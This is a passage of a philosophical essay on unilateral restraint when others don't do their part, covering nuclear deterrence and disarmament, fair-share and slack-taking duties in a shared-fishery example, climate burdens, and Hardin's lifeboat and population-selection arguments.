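A government might reply that its weapons threaten only soldiers. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), accepts that some nuclear attacks could be legitimate, such as depth charges against submarines. More recent American plans for a war with Russia or China, as *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* describes them, rely on limited strikes at military targets. Grisez says that targeting doesn't matter. If fear of mass civilian death deters the enemy, those deaths are part of the threat wherever the missiles are aimed. His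 argument would not apply to a government whose deterrent would be just as effective if every city were empty.

The same reviewer raises a harder possibility, that the weapons deter merely by existing, whatever their owners intend. Grisez had already replied to this suggestion in 1982, arguing that the United States had in fact committed itself to an explicit threat, and that anyone who wanted an innocent deterrent had to explain how to get from that threat to an innocent one. This is a fair challenge, but it concerns American policy at the time and leaves open whether a state could keep a few weapons, threaten nobody and do no wrong.

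A more radical reply accepts that deterrence involves the intention but denies that the intention is wrong. Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), imagines a case where only a sincere intention to retaliate against innocent people can prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the intention is very likely to work, and retaliating would be wrong. He concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. David Lewis takes a similar view in *Devil's Bargains* (1984). Grisez's terrorist doesn't settle the matter, because we might condemn him for his demands, which are also unjust. A better test is a man who saves his family by sincerely threatening a killer's family, without anyone coming to harm. People disagree about whether he does wrong, and I think the absolute case against deterrence is only as strong as the judgement that he does.

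Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argue for disarming even though they expected the Soviet Union to use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions. At best, the West would stay nominally independent but defer to Moscow, as people said Finland did. At worst, it would share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. "We have not held that it is better to be Red than dead," they write. They hold only that a prohibition on murder applies even when obeying it is disastrous.

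### Lackey's sum and his critics

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982) and again in *Immoral Risks* (1985), Douglas Lackey also recommended that the United States give up its nuclear weapons, because he thought this would save lives. Under deterrence, the most likely nuclear war is one in which both sides fire. If the United States disarmed, the most likely would be a one-sided attack on it. Lackey estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Deterrence would therefore have the lower expected death toll only if a one-sided attack after disarmament were more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence, and Lackey did not believe it was.

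The table applies his ratio, taken as exactly fifteen, to three illustrative levels of risk over thirty years.

| Yearly chance of two-sided war under deterrence | Chance over 30 years | Chance of one-sided attack above which deterrence saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | none is high enough |
| 0.1% | 3% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

In the top row, disarmament is the safer policy even if a Soviet attack is certain, while in the bottom row a one in twenty chance of attack is enough to make deterrence safer.

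Two critics replied in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in the summer of 1983. Gregory Kavka's "Doubts about Unilateral Disarmament" disputed Lackey's case for disarming alone. Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin) contrasted unilateral with mutual disarmament. The contrast matters because disarming alone could be better than deterrence but worse than a negotiated reduction, which it might make harder to obtain. Lackey answered both in the same issue, in "Disarmament Revisited." Two years later he still maintained that deterrence failed the utilitarian test.

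A defender of deterrence can dispute both the chance of a one-sided attack used in the sum and Lackey's decision to count only deaths. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, could not reply in kind in 1945, so there is some basis for fearing that a disarmed country would be in danger. Lackey considered deaths the primary effects, though he discussed others elsewhere, including the danger that an armed rival would blackmail a disarmed one. If Soviet domination is itself a great evil, a sum that leaves it out is biased towards disarming.

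Kavka's approach to such choices makes this omission especially important. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he considers decisions in which nobody can put reliable numbers on the chances or the harms. When every option risks a disaster of broadly the same order, he thinks it rational to choose the option that makes disaster least likely. If Soviet domination counts as a disaster comparable to nuclear war, and is more likely after disarmament than war is under deterrence, this principle favours keeping the weapons and makes no use of Lackey's ratio of fifteen.

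McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, weighs the risk of Soviet domination against the risk of nuclear war and favours disarming over the deterrence of his day. He argues that war would be much worse than domination. Most people who lived under Soviet rule found life worth living, he says, while survivors of a nuclear war would probably live under authoritarian governments anyway, and a war might prevent future generations from existing. He also claims that disarming would not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war.

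In symbols, let W be the badness of war and D the badness of domination. Other effects aside, disarming alone is better when

W × (fall in the chance of war) > D × (rise in the chance of domination).

Suppose that disarming cuts the chance of war from 10% to 2% and raises the chance of domination from 5% to 45%, which is less favourable to disarming than McMahan assumes. War must then be more than five times as bad as domination for disarming to be better. If disarming instead cuts the chance of war from 1% to 0.2%, war must be more than fifty times as bad. McMahan concedes that if war is very unlikely under deterrence, disarming can reduce the risk of war only slightly but could make domination much more likely. He therefore gives reasons to think war fairly likely, including false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and missiles accurate enough to tempt each side to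 strike first.

So the result depends mainly on how likely nuclear war is while both sides keep their weapons, compared with how likely attack or domination would be if one side gave them up. The historical record is little help in estimating the first risk. There has been no two-sided nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of such a long peace would be 93% if the risk of war were 0.1% a year, and still 46% if it were 1%. That favours the lower figure by only about two to one, yet the two figures lead to very different results in the table.

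The dangers of disarming, the other side of Lackey's comparison, are no easier to estimate. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez exaggerated the Soviet threat, since a state that struggled to run Poland would hardly want to run the West. The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 supports him, but it happened while the country faced an armed rival. He also feared that disarmament would not last, because a populist government might come to power and rebuild the arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leaders of nuclear-armed states still feel unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically. If they are right, a president who disarmed might soon have a successor who rearmed, and Lackey's comparison would need to include the dangers of rearming.

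Anyone who thinks that war might end humanity can discount much of this, since W may then be thousands of times D. But the argument then depends on how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction, which is just as uncertain.

### Clean hands and other people's costs

People who hold back whatever their rivals do can be accused of keeping a clear conscience while others suffer the consequences. When George, the unemployed chemist in Bernard Williams's example, refuses a job in weapons research, his children go without the income and a more zealous chemist develops the weapons sooner. The citizens of a disarmed country may lose their freedom because their leaders would not make a threat.

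In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer argues against absolute restraint with the example of a political leader who believes that torture is always wrong. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and a captured rebel may know where. Walzer thinks the leader should order the torture, because refusing for the sake of his own conscience would fail the people he had promised to serve. He also thinks the leader should regard himself as guilty for giving the order. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer extends this reasoning to whole communities. In a supreme emergency, when a regime like Nazi Germany threatens the survival of a free society, he holds that its government may do what is otherwise forbidden. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reject this exception, arguing that if killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences, it is wrong in an emergency too.

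Williams answered the charge differently. In "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence" (1976), he distinguished caring about others from caring about being a caring person. George may be self-indulgent if he refuses because he can't bear to think of himself as a weapons scientist, but the charge doesn't apply if he refuses because of what nerve gas does to people. Grisez's opposition to deterrence is likewise concerned with other people, the Soviet civilians he refuses to threaten. A critic who says that disarming protects American consciences at others' expense fails to count those civilians among the others.

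He has also left out everyone who lives outside the quarrel. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey goes beyond adding up utilities and asks whether it is fair to impose such a danger on them. He calculated that the five states practising deterrence held 33% of the world's population. The other two-thirds bore a risk of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and could not impose a similar risk in return. Lackey compares them with the victims of motorists. If nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, deterrence would have to last 10,000 years without a catastrophe to be no deadlier than driving. He doubts that anyone can honestly believe it would last that long. Defenders of deterrence could reply that it also prevents conventional wars, which kill outsiders too, but they would still have to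 explain why the people at risk had no say.

Williams also answered the charge that George is responsible for what the keener chemist would do in his place. If we are as responsible for what others will do when we refuse as for what we do ourselves, a sufficiently ruthless person can give us a duty to do almost anything by threatening something worse. This is a good reason to resist the general principle, but it doesn't show that refusing is always right. Williams thought that Jim, who faces such a person, should probably shoot.

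These replies are strongest where the act would wrong somebody. The killer, the torturer and the state that threatens cities can each point to people they would spare by holding back. The boat owner can't if her 8 tonnes make no difference to the lake. Kant's test, integrity and dissociation might still give her a reason to leave the fish in the water, but a deckhand who loses his job as a result could reasonably ask for whose sake she did it. She could answer only that she was entitled to no more than 12 tonnes, and whether that is true when the other four take 20 depends on what is fair.

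## Fair shares when others do less than theirs

Fairness between people who share a burden usually rests on reciprocity, the idea that I do my part because you are doing yours. H. L. A. Hart's principle about joint enterprises has this form, and in 1964 John Rawls developed it into what he called the duty of fair play. Under Rawls's conditions, which Simmons quotes in *The Principle of Fair Play*, the scheme must be just and benefit its members, it must need the cooperation of everyone or nearly everyone, and cooperating must involve some sacrifice or loss of liberty. Anyone who accepts the benefits then owes it to the others to do his part.

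Until the lake has a scheme, no owner owes another fair play. If all five agree on 12 tonnes and four keep to it, the fifth owes it to them to do the same. Fair play is therefore a strong reason to join a working scheme, but no reason to cut back before the others do. That reason also weakens as members leave, because a quota that only three of the five boats observe no longer has nearly everyone's cooperation.

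Rawls had another principle for places without a scheme. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he relied on the distinction between obligations, which people acquire through acts such as making a promise, and natural duties, which bind them whatever they have done (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Obligation*, 2007). One natural duty is to support just institutions where they exist and to help establish them where they don't, at least when this doesn't require too much sacrifice. This is close to Johnson's duty to seek a collective scheme. The owner should propose a quota, and perhaps help pay for a survey of the fish, but she doesn't have to bankrupt herself.

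Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues that this duty cannot account for as much as many philosophers think, because it demands less as non-compliance grows. An owner on the lake might secure a quota in one evening's talk if her four neighbours were willing. If they were hostile, she might face years of lawsuits, and Rawls's condition that the burden not be too great would excuse her. Another duty must then explain why she should do anything for the people who will need the lake later, and the obvious candidate is beneficence, the duty to help others.

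### Murphy's cap

Liam Murphy thinks of beneficence as a joint project. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he writes, in a passage that *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes. Under his compliance condition, morality must not demand more of a person when others fail to do their part than it would if everyone did it. On the lake, that caps the owner's sacrifice at the cut from 20 tonnes to 12, even if two of her neighbours refuse to cut.

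Murphy applies this to duties to help, not to duties to avoid harm. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that he thinks each individual has a duty not to harm others, whereas the duty to rescue falls on everyone who is in a position to help, and each of them owes only a share of it. It isn't obvious which kind of duty restraint is. On one plausible reading, an owner who comes down to 12 tonnes stops doing damage, while one who goes below 12 helps make up for damage others do. Murphy's cap would then apply only to the cut below 12.

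The usual test case is a variation on Peter Singer's drowning child. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. Nine adults walk away. Most people think that the tenth must save as many as she can. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, gives a smaller version with two children and two passers-by, Jane and John, in which John refuses to help. Murphy accepts that Jane has no duty to save the second child, even if it would take only a trivial sacrifice. Horton considers this counterintuitive enough to tempt people to dismiss the whole objection about fair shares. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, but it does apply to emergencies that keep recurring. That would include overfishing, which recurs every year.

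Horton defends a weaker version of the objection to doing more than one's share. Murphy had argued that a demand to do more isn't unfair in the standard sense, because the demand applies to everyone equally. Horton replies with the example of a prison warden who promises Jake extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month. The warden treats Jake unfairly even if he treats every prisoner that way. But considerations of fairness vary in strength, and Horton thinks the objection should grow stronger as the extra burden increases. Jane's extra burden is tiny and a life is at stake, so she must go back into the water.

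The lake example shows how quickly the extra burden can grow. The table gives each willing owner's catch if they keep the total at 60 tonnes by dividing equally what the other owners leave.

| Boats that keep taking 20 tonnes | Tonnes left for the others | Catch for each of the others | Extra cut below a fair share of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| One | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Two | 20 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
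| Three | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Four | none (already 20 over) | impossible | – |

On Horton's view, an owner could hardly refuse to give up 2 more tonnes to save the lake, but she might reasonably refuse to give up all 12.

### The case for taking up the slack

Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs. Zofia Stemplowska, one of its main defenders, objects that Murphy's fixed shares lead to absurd results. Suppose one adult at the pond effortlessly rescues all ten children. If nobody's duty depends on what others do, the other nine adults still have a duty to save a child each, though none are left in the water. If their duties instead lapse because there is nobody left to save, then what people owe does depend on what others do, and it is hard to see why duties can shrink in response but never grow. Likewise, if four owners on the lake retire,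 nobody would expect the fifth to stay at 12 tonnes.

Murphy also has to choose when to calculate the shares. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine adults arriving at the pond twenty seconds apart, and see no principled way to choose the moment.

These arguments don't show that taking up the slack is fair, and its defenders mostly concede that it isn't. Anja Karnein separates what people owe to third parties from how they stand towards the others who share the duty. On her view, the unfairness gives the boat owner a complaint against the owners who won't cut back, but not an excuse to offer to future users of the lake. The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that if it is unfair that some people pay more because others don't do their share, it is grossly unfair that people in need suffer for the same reason.

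Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, adds that a shirker wrongs both the people he should have rescued and the rescuers who have to carry his burden. Finley's real-world example is Italy, which ran a naval search and rescue programme in the Mediterranean after a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, then appealed to the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. Finley thinks the shirkers are the source of the unfairness, not the principle that others should step in. Like Karnein, Finley suggests that shirkers may owe compensation to those who took up their slack.

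The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had the more practical worry that if everybody knows conscientious people will make up any shortfall, less conscientious people will be more tempted to hold back their contributions. Finley answers that we can predict that someone will contribute nothing and still require him to contribute his share, so the shirker never escapes blame. Finley admits he has no answer if Cohen's point is only about psychology. On the lake, this temptation would be a serious problem, because if three owners promised to absorb any excess, the other two would lose their main reason to stop.

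### Miller's resistance

David Miller accepts more of this than Murphy does, but he denies that justice requires anyone to take up the slack. *Taking up the slack?* (Miller 2013) includes an example very close to the lake, in which countries agree to cut their catch of ocean fish and each receives a fair quota, but some ignore theirs. Miller argues that a country that keeps to its quota has done what justice requires. Those who refuse to do their part are moral agents, unlike a tree that falls across the path to the pond, so responsibility for the remaining harm stays with them.

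He still thinks that those who have done their share can have a humanitarian duty to do more, but no one may force them to. On the lake, a regulator could compel the three willing owners to come down to 12 tonnes, but not to 6.7. If they refused to go that low, they might be selfish but they would not be unjust.

Miller is surely right that the shirkers remain responsible, but we don't usually treat other people's responsibility as settling what we owe their victims. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe ten patients with rabies. Five met an infected dog by chance, and someone deliberately set a sick dog on the other five. The victims of the attack have a claim against the attacker, but all ten patients should have an equal chance of prompt treatment.

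Fixed shares still have defenders. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) argues that three common objections to Murphy fail, and that fair shares provide an account of where our duties end, which defences of slack-taking tend to leave out. This criticism is fair. Finley, for instance, sets aside the question of how much slack people must take up, and "not too costly" gives an owner little help in choosing between 10 tonnes and 6.7.

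An equal split of the extra cut is also as open to dispute as an equal split of the original 12 tonnes. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, points out that a group's duty usually doesn't determine each member's part, just as the guests' shared claim to a birthday cake doesn't determine the size of each slice. The wealthiest of the three owners might have to drop to 3 tonnes so that the one with a loan can take 10.

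### Two boats refuse, or four

The positions differ when two boats keep taking 20 tonnes and three owners are willing to cut, but they differ less when four boats continue. The table is based on the assumption that the stock collapses at any catch above 60 tonnes.

| Position | Two continue, three are willing | Four continue, one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair play | nothing until a scheme is working | nothing |
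| Rawls's natural duty | help to set up a quota, at moderate cost | the same, though the cost is probably higher |
| Murphy | no cut below 12 | no cut below 12 |
| Miller | justice requires no cut below 12, but humanity may require 6.7 | no cut below 12 |
| Karnein, Stemplowska | 6.7 each, unless the loss is too great | nothing, because even a catch of zero fails |

Murphy's position is less stable than it looks in the middle column. If the three owners each stop at 12, the total catch is 76. Because the threshold is sharp, the stock still collapses and their partial restraint saves no fish. A duty to help gives nobody a reason to make a sacrifice that helps no one, so the owners might as well go on taking 20 each unless they have some other reason to stop, such as a duty to take no more than their share.

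If one of the three stays at 12 while the other two go to 6.7, the total is just over 65, and the two have made a large sacrifice for nothing. The three therefore need assurance from each other, even though they no longer expect restraint from the remaining boats. The duty to take up the slack is much easier to defend once the three have agreed among themselves.

When four boats continue, the fifth owner cannot save the lake. The slack-takers agree with Johnson that she has no duty to save it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But if every tonne above 60 does damage, she can still do some good by catching less, and stopping altogether would remove half the excess. Murphy would ask her for a cut of at most 8 tonnes. A slack-taker would ask her to go as far below 12 tonnes as she can afford, which may not be far if she has a loan to repay.

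### Caney's six responses

Doing one's share and doing more are not the only options. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, starts from the observation that a just division of duties gives everybody the protection they are entitled to if everyone complies. When some don't, there must be a shortfall. Either the victims get less protection or somebody else carries more than a just share of the burden, and the question is where the shortfall should fall. Caney lists six responses:

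| Response | Climate example |
|---|---|
| Lower the target | accept more warming than the Paris Agreement's goal of well below 2°C |
| Reallocate responsibilities | willing countries cut emissions further |
| Let policies burden third parties | build a hydroelectric dam that displaces indigenous people |
| Let victims burden those who don't comply | permit acts against them that would normally be wrong |
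| Compromise other moral ideals | flood a valley of great natural value |
| Change the incentives | subsidise clean technology or campaign against fossil fuel subsidies |

The debate between Murphy and his critics is mostly about the second row. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011) supports that response for states, arguing that the human rights violations associated with climate change give willing countries a pro tanto reason (one that other considerations may outweigh) to make up for the others' emissions.

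Caney denies that any one response is right for everybody. It would be implausible to tell a Bangladeshi villager to cut her emissions further, but it might be right to tell a wealthy American to do so. Similarly, on the lake, the owner with spare capital might make up the shortfall while the one in debt campaigns for a licence system. Changing the incentives reduces the shortfall instead of moving it from one person to another, an advantage that Caney's list doesn't bring out. But it takes time, and the fish may run out before it works.

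### Claims after the restraint

Suppose the three owners cut their catch to 6.7 tonnes each and the lake survives. Together they now catch 16 tonnes a year less than their fair shares, which is exactly how much the other two take above theirs. On Finley's view, the three have a good claim to get back the value of the fish they gave up. The other two can't reply that they merely made a different choice about their own affairs, because their extra fish came out of the three owners' catch.

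Rawls considers a case where that reply is available in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Two societies start with equal wealth, equal populations and fast population growth. Both give women equal justice, but in one, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the other, religious and social values that women freely hold keep growth high. Some decades later, the first society is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first for the benefit of the second. He recognises a duty to assist societies too poor to sustain decent institutions, but that duty ends once they can manage their own affairs, as both of these societies can.

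Many people will find this argument plausible. If restrained societies always had to share their gains with unrestrained ones, they would gain little from restraint, and the others would lose little by not restraining themselves. But most of the people who are poorer decades later did not make the choice. A child in the second society did not decide how many siblings or classmates to have. Rawls would not let a child's prospects depend so heavily on her parents' decisions within a single country, and it is not clear why he should allow it between countries.

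His example also leaves out what makes the lake case difficult, because the two societies draw on separate resources and each bears the consequences of its own growth. If they shared a river or an atmosphere, the growing society's choices would also make the other poorer, and the restrained society might have a claim to compensation as well as a right to keep its gains.

Garrett Hardin drew a much harsher conclusion in "Lifeboat Ethics: The Case Against Helping the Poor" (1974). He compared each rich nation to a lifeboat that holds 50 people and has room for ten more, with 100 others swimming around it. If the 50 take everyone aboard, the boat sinks and all of them drown. If they take ten, they lose their margin of safety and have to choose whom to admit. Hardin recommended admitting nobody. Anyone who felt guilty about that could give up his seat, but a less scrupulous swimmer would take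 it. (He had argued in 1968 that appeals to conscience have a similar effect on births.)

To show what sharing would lead to, Hardin compared the United States with seven poorer countries, including Pakistan, Thailand and Colombia, whose combined population was about the same, 210 million. He supposed that the American population would double in 87 years and that the combined population of the seven would double every 21 years. After 87 years, the seven countries would have more than eight people for every American. He also opposed a world food bank, arguing that careless countries would withdraw what careful ones had deposited and their populations would keep growing.

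Hardin's projection has proved much too high. At his rates, the seven countries would have passed one billion people by the mid-2020s, but they have a little under 600 million. Thai women now average well under two children, though rich countries did not cut Thailand off. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten objected in 1975 that birth rates tend to fall when poor people gain better health and more secure incomes. If so, well-designed aid can slow the population growth that Hardin expected it to increase.

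Onora O'Neill challenged Hardin's lifeboat comparison in "Lifeboat Earth" (1975). She argued that the planet as a whole is more like a well-equipped boat, and that people who withhold supplies that everyone aboard could live on may be killing those who die, not just failing to save them. She added that foreign investment and commodity prices can contribute to deaths from hunger, so the people in Hardin's lifeboat may have helped to put the swimmers in the water. Hardin could correctly reply that capacity is limited even if he misjudged the limit, but if the lifeboat has room for ten more people, the limit doesn't justify refusing all of them, as he did.

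### Limits that one person sets for others

In Rawls's two societies and Hardin's lifeboats, each country is a single actor. In practice, restraint also affects people who did not choose it. A government that unilaterally caps emissions reduces the prospects of citizens who voted against the cap and of children who could not vote.

Miller thinks a state must meet its duties of justice whatever its citizens prefer, but should consider their preferences before acting on humanitarian duties. This suggests that a government could hold its citizens to their fair share without asking them, but would need their support to make up for what other countries fail to do. Stemplowska would not let voters refuse this extra help when people are in dire need, because she thinks others may enforce the duty to help them.

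Either way, the government has to decide who at home pays. Caney gives the example of feed-in tariffs, which pay households for the solar power they sell to the grid. Wealthier households can afford the panels, while everyone's bills cover the payments, so poorer people subsidise richer ones. Foreigners can bear costs too. A carbon tax that covers the transport of goods may price African farmers out of their export markets. So a country may do its fair share as a nation while some of its citizens, and some foreigners, bear far more than theirs.

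When company directors hold back, they give up their shareholders' money. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued before a Delaware court that directors should hold back more often. Most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose when one company profits by damaging the wider economy, and the shareholder concluded that directors who owe duties to these investors must not pursue such profits. Someone who owned a fifth of each of the five boats would indeed want them to catch 60 tonnes in total. But the court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to investors as owners of that particular company.

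This doesn't force directors to fish the lake empty. Delaware law gives them wide discretion over what will benefit the company in the long run, and it lets a firm register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of others its conduct affects. Morally, if shareholders would have no right to catch more than 12 tonnes themselves, they can't acquire that right by hiring a manager to do it for them. But a manager who goes down to 6.7 tonnes is being generous with other people's money, so she should probably ask the shareholders first. She has at least as much reason to ask the crew, who have more at stake than shareholders, who can sell their shares.

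## The population argument: does voluntary restraint breed itself out?

Every position so far assumes that some people are willing to hold back. Hardin argued in 1968 that appeals to their conscience would, in the long run, eliminate them. His essay was about how many children people have. Its famous overgrazed pasture was only an illustration, as *Population Growth and the Governance of Complex Institutions*, a chapter from the American research centre CGO, points out.

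He thought the welfare state had turned childbearing into a commons. If each family had to live on its own resources, parents who had more children than they could feed would lose some of them and leave fewer descendants. When everybody helps to pay for everybody's children, that check disappears, and parents are in much the same position as the herdsman who adds an animal. A government could ask people to have smaller families, but Hardin believed that this would defeat itself:

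1. People differ in how strongly they respond to appeals to limit births.
2. Those who respond have fewer children than those who don't.
3. Children tend to take after their parents in this respect, through genes or upbringing.
4. So each generation contains a smaller share of responsive people, and the appeal gradually destroys the conscience it relies on.

Hardin took the idea from Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and a grandson of the naturalist. Darwin had predicted that *Homo contracipiens*, the variety of human that uses contraception, might die out and leave the world to *Homo progenitivus*, the variety with an instinct to have children. He thought this might take hundreds of generations. Two hundred generations is about five thousand years, but Hardin wanted people to give up the freedom to breed "very soon". Genetic change that slow gives him little reason to object to appeals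 to conscience in this century or the next.

Hardin says his argument works just as well if parents pass on their attitudes through upbringing rather than genes, and he asks what the point of education is if attitudes can't be passed on this way. But most education comes from people other than parents, and habits can spread much faster than genes. A girl with five siblings can learn from a teacher, a friend or a television serial that two children are enough. A group that has few children can therefore last if it recruits. Catholic priests have officially had no children for about nine centuries, yet the Church has kept recruiting other people's sons. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful, because too few converts came.

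Hardin was too quick to claim that his argument also applies to any commons where society appeals to people's consciences. A boat owner who limits her catch to 12 tonnes doesn't have fewer children as a result. Careful owners disappear from the lake only if they go bankrupt or sell up, as careful firms may in a competitive market. Whether they do depends on how much their restraint costs them.

### Condemned either way

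Hardin also argued that an appeal to conscience puts the person who hears it in what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called a double bind, in which someone receives two contradictory messages and loses whichever one he obeys. A man exploiting a commons is told openly that others will condemn him as irresponsible if he carries on. The unspoken message is that if he stops, they will secretly think him "a simpleton who can be shamed into standing aside" while they continue. Hardin believed this endangered people's mental health, and he cited Bateson's theory that double binds help cause schizophrenia. Later research has found little support for that theory.

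The moral complaint doesn't depend on the psychiatry. Hardin calls talk of responsibility without sanctions "an attempt to get something for nothing". Suppose a couple who would like three children stop at two because their government asks them to, while their neighbours have three. Both families' children will use the same schools and reservoir. The couple have given up a child they wanted, the neighbours share the benefit, and the government gives the couple nothing in return.

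As on the lake, the neighbours are free riding only if the restraint does some good. Hardin can still call the restraint both unfair and futile, because the neighbours exploit the couple now and the restraint stops doing any good only later, when people like the couple have died out.

The secret contempt is not inevitable, though. Hardin's examples are American presidents who gave up nothing themselves when they urged unions to moderate their wage demands and steel companies to hold down their prices. A woman who has stopped at two children and thinks well of others who do the same sends no second message of contempt. Hardin gives no evidence about how often people hear such a message.

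### The arithmetic of selection

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Half of all couples are restrained and have two children each, and the rest have three. Everybody grows up, finds a partner of the same type and has children. The table gives the restrained share of the population under two assumptions about what children learn.

| Generation | Every child copies its parents | One in five of the other couples' children adopts restraint |
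|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 31% | 54% |
| 3 | 23% | 55% |
| In the long run | 0% | 60% |

The middle column shows Hardin's prediction. In the right-hand column, no child of restrained parents gives up restraint, and recruits from other families more than make up for the restrained couples' smaller families. As long as nobody leaves, the restrained share of the population settles at three times the proportion of other couples' children who join, so it settles at 30% if one in ten joins. If a third or more join, the restrained eventually become the whole population. If one in five children of restrained parents leaves and one in five of the other children joins, the restrained share settles at 37%.

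Even if restraint survives, it may not stop the population growing. If 60% of couples have two children and 40% have three, the average is 2.4, so each generation is a fifth larger than the one before. This is slower than the 50% growth if every couple had three, but a finite valley would still fill up.

The middle column also looks worse than it is. Suppose the population starts at 100. With perfect inheritance it reaches 219 after three generations, compared with 338 if nobody had shown restraint. Its growth rate rises as the restrained become rarer, but it never catches up, because the other couples don't have extra children to replace those never born. In the long run it stays at half the size it would have been, so it reaches any given size about 1.7 generations later, a delay of nearly fifty years. So even if conscience dies out, as it does on Hardin's assumptions, the original restraint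 isn't futile unless all that matters is whether the population ever reaches some fatal size.

### How closely children follow their parents

*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports a correlation between people's number of siblings and number of children of 0.175 for women and 0.128 for men. The data come from a 2011 French survey of about 120,000 women and 62,000 men born between 1932 and 1966. In that sample, the size of the family a woman grew up in accounts for about 3% of the variation in the size of the family she has. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early investigation of the British upper classes that found similar correlations between mothers and daughters, from 0.04 to 0.21.

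The model matches the French figure for women if 59% of restrained couples' children and 41% of other couples' children choose restraint. The restrained share then falls from 50% to 48% and stays there. If family size is a habit that people pick up at home and can drop, selection this weak makes almost no difference. How attractive a small family looks to young people in general matters far more.

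However, the link between parents' and children's family sizes may get stronger as birth control spreads. Vogl (2016) found that, in 40 developing countries, daughters' family sizes came to resemble their mothers' more closely late in the fertility transition, the historical shift from large families to small ones. Studies of twins and relatives suggest that genes play a part. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that heritability, the share of variation in family size due to genetic differences, was close to zero before the transition and is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 after it. A plausible explanation is that a taste for large families has more influence on how many children people have once they can choose.

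Collins and Page worked out how this would change population forecasts. The United Nations assumes that fertility in low-fertility countries will fluctuate around a long-run average. Collins and Page instead assume that each generation's fertility moves towards the family size the average child grows up in. This is larger than the average number of children per woman, because big families contain more of the children. In the model, if women average 1.8 children, the average child grows up in a family with 2.8 children. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 30% of the gap, or 0.3 children per generation. By the end of the century, women worldwide would average 2.21 children rather than 1.82, and the population in 2100 would be 12.4 billion rather than 11.3 billion.

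The weak French correlation doesn't refute this, because a heritability of 0.3 would produce a correlation of only about 0.15 between one parent and a child. The disagreement is about children who depart from their parents' example. In the two-type model, a daughter who gives up the large-family habit no longer passes it on, whereas a daughter who carries genes that favour a large family, but has one child because she is busy or poor, may still pass those genes to that child. Genetic selection can therefore continue even when most children don't behave like their parents.

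It also continues only if nothing else pushes births down, and Collins and Page say that new ways of living could delay or reverse the rise they predict. Their model has North American fertility climbing to 2.67 by 2100, but so far the US rate has fallen, reaching a record low of 1.6 in 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026). One of the two has since accepted, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that it is fair to question whether selection will bring fertility back above replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces the last.

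*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models both forces. In its model, people take their preferences from their parents but can copy their way of life from others. When a small-family lifestyle first appears, many people turn out to prefer it, and births fall. The minority who still want large families then have more children, and births recover as those children inherit the preference. The recovery is complete if children always share their parents' preferences, but only partial if some don't. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* reports the conclusion that low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that discourage childbearing keep appearing. They have kept appearing over the past century, through changes such as reliable contraception, paid work for most women and long years of education, although researchers disagree about how much each one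 mattered.

Some demographers doubt that even a large-family minority would keep the population growing. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give a simple condition. Let F be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p the proportion of them who also choose large families. Without recruits, the high-fertility group shrinks if

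p × F < 1.

A woman with three children has about 1.5 daughters on average, so at least two-thirds of the daughters must follow their mothers into the high-fertility group for it to maintain its size. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters follow them, which gives 0.96 high-fertility daughters per woman. The whole population slowly shrinks, even though a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women join the high-fertility group.

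A Swedish study is evidence against one reply to Hardin's argument, that parents who have few children might invest so much in each that they end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that small families raised their descendants' social position but left fewer descendants. However, people tend to imitate those of higher status, so these descendants may be well placed to persuade others to have small families.

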